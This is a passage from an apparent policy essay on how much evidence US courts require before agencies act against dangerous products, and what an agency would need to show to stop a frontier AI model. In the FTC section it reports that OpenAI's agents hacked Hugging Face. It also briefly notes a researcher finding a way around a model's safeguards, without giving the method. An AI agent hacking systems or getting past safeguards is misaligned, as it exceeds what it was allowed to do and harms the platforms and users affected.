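Casper and colleagues have a better case about disclosure. Five of the 17 researchers who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry positions that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", but they did not name those authors or their affiliations. A legislator who reads a call for a "high evidentiary standard" should be told that some of its signatories have a financial stake in the rules.

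This was a failure of disclosure, but the article itself doesn't fit the tobacco pattern very well. Its signatories also wanted an early warning system and more openness from developers, and cigarette companies trying to keep a question unresolved would have been unlikely to ask for either.

### Companies that warn about their own products

The cigarette makers depended on acting together. According to the D.C. Circuit, they agreed in 1953 that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than a competitor's, since that would have implied that cigarettes were risky. AI developers compete partly on safety, and several publicly warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. They also back opposing sides in politics. Casado's firm, a16z, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first funders of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with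 more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

Critics answer that warnings can be good for business, since they make a product sound powerful and may win the company influence over the rules. As with the puzzle about quotations, it is hard to tell whether they are right, because a sincere developer and a cynical one would issue the same warning.

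A company's conduct is more informative when it goes against the company's own interests. Liggett was the only cigarette maker to break with the others. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs, and helped the government's lawyers against its competitors. Judge Kessler accepted that it had left the conspiracy. An AI developer that publishes an embarrassing test result also gives something up. A company sacrifices much less by giving a speech about the long-term future of humanity, and it can warn about extinction without disclosing a fault in the model it sells today.

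The tobacco comparison may mislead most about where the doubt comes from. Cigarette companies had to create doubt because the science was going against them. With frontier AI, there is already plenty of doubt, because tests are unreliable and nobody has a theory that predicts what the next model will do. Instead of hiring friendly scientists, a developer that wants to avoid regulation can leave awkward questions unstudied, much as chemical makers did when the law gave them no general duty to test. Since this requires no plan to create doubt, there would be no memo about one to find later.

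### Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

It is useful to ask people who want more evidence what would change their minds. Someone with honest doubts can usually say in advance what result would settle them. The cigarette companies kept the same position through the Surgeon General's report and decades of later research. Casado passes this test in part, because his definition of marginal risk indicates what kind of evidence he wants, but not how to measure it or how many incidents would convince him.

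It also helps to check whether people hold both sides to the same standard. A company that demands the raw data behind a critical study should release the data behind its own studies. People who find the evidence too thin should be willing to have more collected, for instance through incident reports, unless they have another objection, such as the cost or the loss of trade secrets.

The most telling comparison is between what a company says in public and what its staff write to one another, but outsiders can rarely make it in time. In the tobacco case, getting the internal documents took decades and many subpoenas. Protecting whistleblowers might bring such documents out sooner.

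Reed and colleagues describe several ways to make it harder to manufacture doubt. Drug researchers enter clinical trials in a public register, which makes it easier to notice when results are never published, and AI developers could register safety tests in the same way before running them. Italy taxes drug companies' promotional spending to fund independent research, so the companies don't choose the scientists their money supports. Governments can also penalize people who hide conflicts of interest. In 2017 France fined a scientist €50,000 for testifying about the costs of air pollution without disclosing that an oil company was paying him.

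## How much evidence do US courts demand from an agency that acts before harm occurs?

When a US agency restricts a product, the companies affected can usually ask a court to cancel the decision, a process called judicial review. Judges consider whether Congress gave the agency the power to act and whether the agency's evidence supports the decision. They have seldom required proof that the product has already hurt somebody, but they have sometimes demanded so much evidence of risk that an agency needed years to produce it, or gave up. An agency that tried to restrict an AI model would face the same tests.

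### The power to act

Until 2024, if a statute was ambiguous about an agency's powers, judges had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. This rule was known as *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court abolished it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), ruling that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to adopt it.

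In *Loper Bright*, Roberts noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires judges to defer to agencies' factual findings and policy choices. Congress can also still deliberately give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

People often confuse these kinds of deference because judges justify all of them by the agency's expertise. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, an article published shortly before the ruling, distinguishes several meanings of the word. An agency may understand a statute well because it was the first to apply it, be better placed than a judge to make policy, or know more science than a judge does. Since the ruling, an agency's interpretation of a statute has carried less weight in court, although its scientific expertise has not diminished.

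Sweeping rules also face the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Evidence of harm, however strong, can't substitute for that authorisation. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Earlier that year, the Court had blocked a rule from OSHA, the workplace safety agency, that would have required about 84 million people to be vaccinated against Covid or tested regularly. The justices knew that Covid was killing people, but the majority thought Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general.

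### The evidence in the record

Judges normally review the evidence in the administrative record, which contains the studies, public comments and explanations the agency had when it made its decision. The agency can't defend that decision with a better study it found afterwards.

Most rules have to pass the "arbitrary and capricious" test. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on considerations Congress did not intend, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts its evidence. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, but it cancelled the order in 1981 because carmakers planned to use belts that people could detach, and officials were no longer sure the order would save lives. The Supreme Court held that the cancellation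 was arbitrary because the officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. Justice Byron White added that an agency can't justify its decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty".

For some rules, Congress chose the "substantial evidence" test instead. The agency then needs enough evidence that a reasonable person might accept it as adequate, even if another reasonable person would reach the opposite conclusion. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considers this test stricter than the arbitrary-and-capricious test. But Antonin Scalia, then a D.C. Circuit judge, argued in 1984 that both tests require the same factual support.

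Both tests apply to the judge's review. The agency may have to meet a different standard, such as "more likely than not", when it makes its own decision. The judge then asks only whether a reasonable official could have concluded that the standard was met.

### Benzene

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In February 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment, plus roughly $200 million on running costs in the first year. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

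There was strong evidence about high exposures but very little about 10 parts per million. A study of two Ohio factories found seven leukaemia deaths where researchers expected 1.4. It at first reported exposures of no more than 15 parts per million, but levels at one factory turned out to have been above 100. A Dow Chemical study found three deaths among 594 workers exposed to low levels, when 0.2 would have been normal, but all three men had probably also worked with other suspect chemicals.

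OSHA filled the gap with a general policy on substances that cause cancer. Under this policy, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as companies could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since driving carries some risk and people don't call it unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a "significant risk" before it could act. Stevens wrote that OSHA had put the burden of proof on companies, which Congress had done in some other laws on toxic substances but not in this one.

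In his U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Stevens rejected the government lawyers' warning that OSHA would now have to wait for workers to die. He wrote that OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He suggested that a 1-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a chance of 1 in 1,000. He left OSHA to choose a level between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

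OSHA might have passed this test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, half the rate Stevens thought might be significant. But OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and made no finding that a risk of that size was significant.

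Read literally, Stevens's standard can prevent OSHA from regulating the chemical with the higher expected death toll because the evidence about it is weaker. The standard required OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". Suppose officials are 60% sure that one chemical kills 1 worker in 500 and 40% sure that another kills 1 in 50, and think each is otherwise harmless. The expected toll is 1.2 deaths per 1,000 workers for the first chemical and 8 per 1,000 for the second, but OSHA could regulate only the first.

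Only three of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion that set this standard. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but he also wanted it to weigh costs against benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the whole decision to OSHA. The other four dissented. Still, significant risk became the test used in practice for OSHA's health standards.

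OSHA restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. By then it estimated that breathing 10 parts per million throughout a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in 1989 that excess exposures between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. OSHA was partly to blame for the delay, since it took seven years after the ruling to produce the kind of estimate it had called impossible.

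The test did not stop OSHA from regulating. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its limits on cotton dust, which had given many textile workers a disabling lung disease. A lower court later accepted a stricter limit on asbestos but rejected a ban on spraying asbestos products for lack of evidence, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock*. In 1985 OSHA decided that it had too little evidence to lower the dust limits in cottonseed mills. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in a brief that every medical expert had agreed the dust was biologically active and had recommended medical checks, partly to find out how large the risk was.

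### Formaldehyde and asbestos

In the 1970s, many Americans insulated their houses with a foam that gave off formaldehyde gas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the foam from homes and schools in April 1982, after a six-year investigation. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban a year later in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

The Commission had measurements from 1,164 homes insulated with the foam, where the air contained 0.08 parts per million of formaldehyde on average over nine years, compared with 0.03 in homes without it. It also had a study in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing about 14.3 parts per million. A computer model calculated from these figures that nine years in an insulated home would raise a person's risk of cancer by between 0 and 51 in a million.

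Clark had a good objection to the measurements. The Commission wanted to know the risk in an average home, but 827 of the 1,164 readings came from homes whose occupants had complained. The Commission didn't explain why it had not tested a random sample.

His objection to the rat study was weaker. He thought a study of 240 animals had a large margin of error, and that 20 more or fewer cancers would have drastically altered the estimate. But if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 15 cases of the 103 observed. The sample size was a minor problem compared with extrapolating from rats to people exposed to a dose nearly 180 times lower.

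The industry also cited 11 studies of about 10,000 workers, none of which found a statistically significant increase in cancer. Clark conceded that these studies could hardly have detected the risk. At 51 extra cases per million people, a group of 10,000 would have about half an extra case. He nevertheless vacated the ban, reasoning that a precise estimate needed precise data. The Commission (CPSC) asked for a rehearing, alleging significant errors of fact and law, but the ruling stood. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in humans. That finding supports the Commission's assumption about the gas, but not its estimate of the risk from the foam.

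The EPA's asbestos ban failed in court even though nobody doubted that asbestos killed people. The agency began work on the rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It expected the ban to save 148 lives, or 202 if it gave future lives the same weight as present ones, at a cost of $450–800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back for lack of substantial evidence.

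The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. Smith read this to mean that the EPA had to estimate the costs and benefits of each milder measure, starting with the mildest, before it could ban a product. The EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing further. It had also declined to study the dangers of substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

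On the EPA's lower estimate of lives saved, the whole rule cost about $3–5.4 million per life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe cost $43–76 million. These figures were high partly because the EPA had counted only the lives saved by 2000, even though asbestos diseases take decades to develop. It asked the court to consider lives saved after 2000 as an unquantified benefit. Smith refused to let a benefit that the EPA could have estimated outweigh such large costs.

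After this ruling, the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the law (Rothschild 2024). Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported.

### Leaded petrol

The EPA had more success with lead in petrol, although it could not isolate the harm from that source. People also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Nobody could tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from. But lead was poisonous, people absorbed it from the air, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years.

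Manufacturers argued that the Clean Air Act required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel initially overturned the rule as arbitrary, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Congress had allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health". Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that danger doesn't require injury, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so Congress must have wanted the EPA to act before harm occurred. He also rejected the manufacturers' fallback argument that harm had to be probable. He thought danger depended on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a small chance of severe harm could count. Under this test, the EPA could act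 in the 40% example that Stevens's wording seems to exclude.

Wright contrasted this with another section of the same Act, which at the time let the EPA list an air pollutant for national limits only if it had an "adverse effect" on health. He read those words as requiring actual harm. Listing a pollutant imposed expensive duties on every state, so it made sense for Congress to ask for firmer proof.

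The Environmental Law Reporter took the close vote as a sign that judges still found it hard to review decisions about the future. In 1977 Congress largely settled the matter by rewriting several sections of the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

*Ethyl* relied partly on a kind of deference that *Loper Bright* ended. Wright said the EPA's interpretation of "endanger" deserved great weight, but he also concluded after a long analysis of his own that it was correct, so a court could probably reach the same result today.

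### Predictions that nothing will go wrong

Courts' deference to an agency's predictions can also help the agency avoid precautions. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. It admitted that this was uncertain, because water might get into the store, but thought a leak improbable. Its staff calculated that a meteor big enough to damage the store would strike a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. Environmentalists sued, and the rulemaking and litigation took over ten years, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983).

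In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, citing Justice Stevens's benzene opinion, wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The Commission won partly because it had disclosed the uncertainty, explained why the uncertainty didn't matter much for individual licences, and offset it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere.

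In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted another prediction of no harm. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in a local market, predicting that the changes were unlikely to hurt women and minority owners. It had asked the public for evidence and received little, and a lower court objected that the evidence was insufficient. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act creates no general duty "to conduct or commission" empirical studies.

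An agency that wants to restrict a product can use the same argument. Clark faulted the Consumer Product Safety Commission for not testing a random sample of homes. Since *Prometheus*, a judge who made that criticism would have to point to a statute that requires such a study, or explain why the existing evidence was inadequate without it.

### How much the wording matters

The six cases look less contradictory alongside the statutes that the judges applied:

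| Case | What Congress told the agency | Test of the evidence | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* (1976) | Restrict additives that "will endanger" health | Arbitrary and capricious | Agency |
| Benzene (1980) | Set limits "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety | Substantial evidence | Industry |
| *Gulf South* (1983) | Ban products that pose an "unreasonable risk" if no standard would suffice | Substantial evidence | Industry |
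| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Consider the environmental effects of a decision | Arbitrary and capricious | Agency |
| *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991) | Control "unreasonable risk" by the "least burdensome" means | Substantial evidence | Industry |
| *Prometheus* (2021) | Review ownership rules in the public interest | Arbitrary and capricious | Agency |

In these six cases, the agency lost whenever Congress had required substantial evidence and won whenever it hadn't. But six famous cases are not a fair sample, and other cases break the pattern. OSHA won the cotton dust case under the substantial evidence test, and the government lost *State Farm* under the looser one.

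Statutory wording also decided a 2023 D.C. Circuit case about a federal assessment of whether lobster and Jonah crab fishing threatened the North Atlantic right whale, of which only a few hundred remain. Officials had given the whale the benefit of the doubt by using worst-case assumptions. The judges ruled against them because the Endangered Species Act refers to what is "likely".

Judges' attitudes matter too. If one judge had changed sides in *Ethyl*, the EPA would have lost under the same statutory wording. All three of industry's victories in the table passed through the Fifth Circuit, which had ruled against the benzene limit before the Supreme Court did. Companies often have some choice of court, and the chemicals law let them challenge the asbestos ban in any regional court of appeals. A legislature can't choose the judges who will hear a future case, but it can write "may endanger"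 instead of "unreasonable risk" and leave out a duty to try every milder measure first.

### Decisions since 2025

Since *Loper Bright*, courts have deferred less to agencies on the law but have mostly continued to defer on the facts. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the federal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Courts had previously accepted opposite interpretations of the same statute from different administrations, but this time the judges interpreted it themselves. In June the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges need not follow the Federal Communications Commission's interpretation of a statute, even if nobody challenged it when it was new. A company may therefore be able to dispute an agency's interpretation years later, when someone tries to enforce it.

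On questions of fact, the Court reaffirmed *Baltimore Gas* in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had wanted regulators to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining. Kavanaugh wrote that judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes speculative or scientific judgements of this kind. Again, the ruling helped a project go ahead.

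An agency's position is much easier when the company bears the burden of proof, as a case about flavoured e-cigarettes shows. Congress had required makers of new tobacco products to show that selling them would be appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA rejected applications for flavoured products because the companies had too little evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the danger to young people. The companies argued that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (April 2025). It sent a narrower issue back to the lower court.

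In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 law on emergency economic powers did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which demands clear authority from Congress, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

### The executive order on science

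On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It directs agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about its uncertainties and free from conflicts of interest, and to publish the data and models behind important decisions. Agencies also may not rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The order cites the right whale case as an example of past mistakes.

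An executive order can change what agencies put in the record, though not the statute or the tests that courts apply. The order discourages officials from erring on the side of overprotection, which Stevens had allowed them to do. It also puts political appointees in charge of complaints that an agency has broken the rules. Many scientists objected that this would let the administration reject findings it disliked, although few of them would oppose reproducibility or openness as such.

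Requiring an agency to be open about its methods can also help it in court. The Fifth Circuit faulted the EPA for revealing one of its methods of estimating asbestos exposure only after the hearings had closed, when nobody could challenge it.

### Delay before anyone sues

Officials start preparing for judicial review long before their agency publishes a rule. They can't predict which objection will persuade a judge, so they try to answer all of them. OSHA's explanation of its benzene limit filled 184 printed pages, and the record for another agency's rule on formaldehyde foam ran to 102 volumes, yet courts struck down both rules.

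In 2012 the GAO found that the safety and health standards OSHA had issued since 1981 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict judicial review, so the courts were responsible for only part of the delay.

OSHA tried to speed up its rulemaking by setting exposure limits for 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many of OSHA's exposure limits still date from 1971.

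An agency may also turn to methods that are easier to defend. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the US car safety agency lost court cases over its early standards and shifted its effort to recalls. A standard can prevent accidents in cars not yet built, while a recall deals with defects in cars already on the road. Strict court review can therefore push a regulator to act after harm even if the statute lets it act before.

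Not everyone accepts that courts slow agencies down this much. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined decades of federal rules and found little evidence that procedural requirements had generally made rulemaking slow or rare. Their finding is compatible with serious delays at OSHA, which has to meet an unusually demanding test, and suggests that the problem is worst for agencies that must prove a risk.

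### Protection against arbitrary power

Defenders of strict review worry about what agencies would do without it. If OSHA could have cut exposure to every suspected carcinogen as far as companies could afford, it would have had power over thousands of substances without having to show that any particular cut would help anyone. Stevens doubted that Congress meant to grant such power without a "clear mandate", an early version of the reasoning behind the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who agreed with him, wrote that "perfect safety is a chimera". Powell argued that an agency that ignores costs will spend too much on some dangers and save fewer lives than it could with the same money.

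The formaldehyde case gives their argument some support. The Commission extended its ban to schools after receiving only one complaint about a school, which it had not investigated. Clark suspected that it had included schools to avoid the stricter procedures of another statute. A company with a harmless product needs someone outside the agency to catch decisions like this.

Strict review can also protect the public from an agency that abandons a precaution too easily. After *State Farm*, the government had to reconsider its decision on airbags and automatic belts, and in 1984 it issued a new requirement. Congress later required airbags, and the government estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017.

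## What would a US agency have to show to stop an AI model today?

Congress has not given any agency the power to license frontier AI models or to take one off the market because it is dangerous. An agency that wanted to stop a model would have to use a law written for something else. Several might apply, and each requires the government to show something different:

| Power | What the government must show | Main difficulty with a frontier model |
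|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices (Federal Trade Commission) | The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", who can't reasonably avoid it, and its benefits don't outweigh the injury | Courts haven't settled how likely "likely" is |
| Deceptive practices (same agency) | A claim that matters to customers is likely to mislead them | The company may have promised very little |
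| Product safety (Consumer Product Safety Commission) | The product presents an "unreasonable risk of injury" and no feasible standard would protect the public | A model on a remote server may not be a consumer product |
| Export control (Commerce Department) | The technology is "essential to the national security", or exporting it may help certain military or weapons programmes | Using a model over the internet may not count as an export |
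| Emergency economic powers (the president) | There is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | The law exempts "informational materials" |

### How likely is "likely"?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its unfairness power against almost any kind of business, so this power suits a general-purpose technology better than the others do. The unfairness power used to be even broader. In 1978 the FTC tried to ban all advertising to children as "immoral, unscrupulous, and unethical". In response, Congress refused to fund the agency, which had to close for several days, as appeals judge Tjoflat recounted in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). In 1980 the commissioners set out a narrower test based on consumer injury, which Congress later wrote into the statute.

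LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested for cancer. Somebody, probably its billing manager, installed a file-sharing program on an office computer, which exposed a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services by falsely claiming that the file was spreading. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get the file. The FTC had no evidence that anyone had used the data to commit fraud.

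An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that the exposure had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners overruled him in July 2016. They interpreted "likely to cause" as "significant risk", so a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large enough, even if that injury probably wouldn't happen. Judge Wright had interpreted "endanger" similarly in the leaded petrol case.

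The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed when it put the FTC's order on hold that November. The judges accepted that "likely" did not require a high probability, but they would not apply it to "something that has a low likelihood", according to the passages quoted in *Court grants stay in FTC v. LabMD* (Dissent, 2016). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the judges gave no guidance on the range in between. The court decided the case on a different point in 2018, so the meaning of "likely" is still open. Since *Loper Bright*, the FTC can't count on judges to defer to its interpretation.

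The choice between these readings matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a data leak gives each of 9,300 people an independent 1% chance of being defrauded. On average there will be 93 victims, and there will almost certainly be at least one. Now suppose an AI model creates a 1% chance of a single attack that injures 9,300 people. The expected number of victims is again 93, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt. The commissioners' reading would cover both cases, but under the Eleventh Circuit's reading the FTC could probably stop only the leak.

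### Orders that are too vague

In 2018, Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but he cancelled the FTC's order anyway because it required LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme without identifying any particular practice the company had to stop. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes his complaint that the order "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished". He thought a narrower order, such as one requiring LabMD to stop employees installing unauthorised programs, might have been easy to enforce.

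An order telling a developer to make its model "reasonably safe" would have the same fault. But a more precise order would require the FTC to know which safeguards work, and even frontier AI developers are often unsure of that.

The LabMD case took almost five years from the FTC's complaint to the ruling, and the laboratory had closed by then. The FTC can move faster by asking a federal judge for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It can also write general rules against unfair practices, but Congress lets it propose one only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. Prevalence is hard to establish when the danger comes from one new model.

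### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and made it public on September 30. According to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official said that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already concerned about the companies when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The hack made the issue more urgent.

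On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In the latest reported step, on October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

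The FTC didn't have to prove any injury to reach this stage. Courts generally enforce an agency's demand for documents if the investigation is within its powers and the documents are reasonably relevant. The FTC can therefore obtain the kind of internal records that showed how many ephedra users had complained to Metabolife. It also plans to question the evaluation group METR.

These demands don't stop anyone from selling a model, although Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Such investigations can also take years. In September 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that the FTC had been investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT since 2023.

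The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is also considering a deception case, in which it would not have to prove injury. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on similar grounds on October 14, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot. In an unfairness case, the FTC could cite an actual incident, the Hugging Face hack, but it would still have to connect the hack to substantial injury to consumers.

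### The model the government did stop

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

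The order followed a report from an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

The Commerce Department could act without resolving this dispute. It can tell a company by private letter that the company needs an export licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

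The legal basis was still doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never receives its weights, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

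The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Three days later, the Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

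The government stopped a frontier model without proving that it had harmed anyone. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was justified, because the government published neither its evidence nor a test that Anthropic had failed. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". A company in that position can't know what it has to fix, and neither can its competitors.

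The other two powers look less useful. The emergency economic powers law would require a president to tie the danger to a foreign threat, and the ruling against President Trump's tariffs shows that the Supreme Court won't read that law as broadly as a president might like. Product safety law works better when AI is part of a physical product. In October 2025, for example, the federal car safety agency opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after reports of cars running red lights.

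### Is a model's output speech?

If a restriction on AI counts as a restriction on speech, the government may have to meet a much higher standard of proof. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state had to show a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to minors. The state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and small effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. California argued that legislators could predict such a link from conflicting studies, but Scalia replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

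It is unclear whether this standard would apply to an AI model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if the company has no free speech right in that output, its users may have a right to receive information. It is harder to say whether the Constitution protects a model's weights. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that it protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people can't read weights in that way.

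Judges require less proof when a law targets something other than the content of speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but they accepted the government's forecast that China might misuse Americans' data. An agency would therefore do better to restrict what a model enables people to do than the ideas it expresses, though a model does both through words.

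### A hypothetical case

Suppose an independent evaluator reports that an unreleased model gives novices substantial help with making a biological weapon. The developer plans to release it next month, and nobody has been hurt. The FTC asks a federal judge to block the release.

The FTC first has to identify an unfair practice. Training or testing the model would be a poor choice, since neither exposes consumers to it. Releasing the model without a safeguard against this kind of help is a better choice, and the planned release date is evidence that the company "is about to violate" the law. If the company had no plans to release the model, the FTC would have to rely on the risk of theft or misuse by staff, which is much harder to prove.

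The injury would clearly be substantial, and people could not reasonably avoid it, since the victims of an attack may never have used the model. It shouldn't matter that the victims weren't the developer's customers, because in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) a federal appeals court held a company responsible for software that fraudsters had used to write cheques on strangers' bank accounts.

The weakest part of the FTC's case would be showing that the release is "likely" to cause the injury. The evaluator's report shows that the model helps novices, but an attack also requires someone who wants to carry one out, gets past the model's other safeguards, obtains the materials and succeeds in the practical work. If each of these four conditions independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The FTC could win under the commissioners' reading of "likely" but would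 probably lose under the Eleventh Circuit's. *Neovi* would not help the FTC much, because that company's software had already been used for fraud many times.

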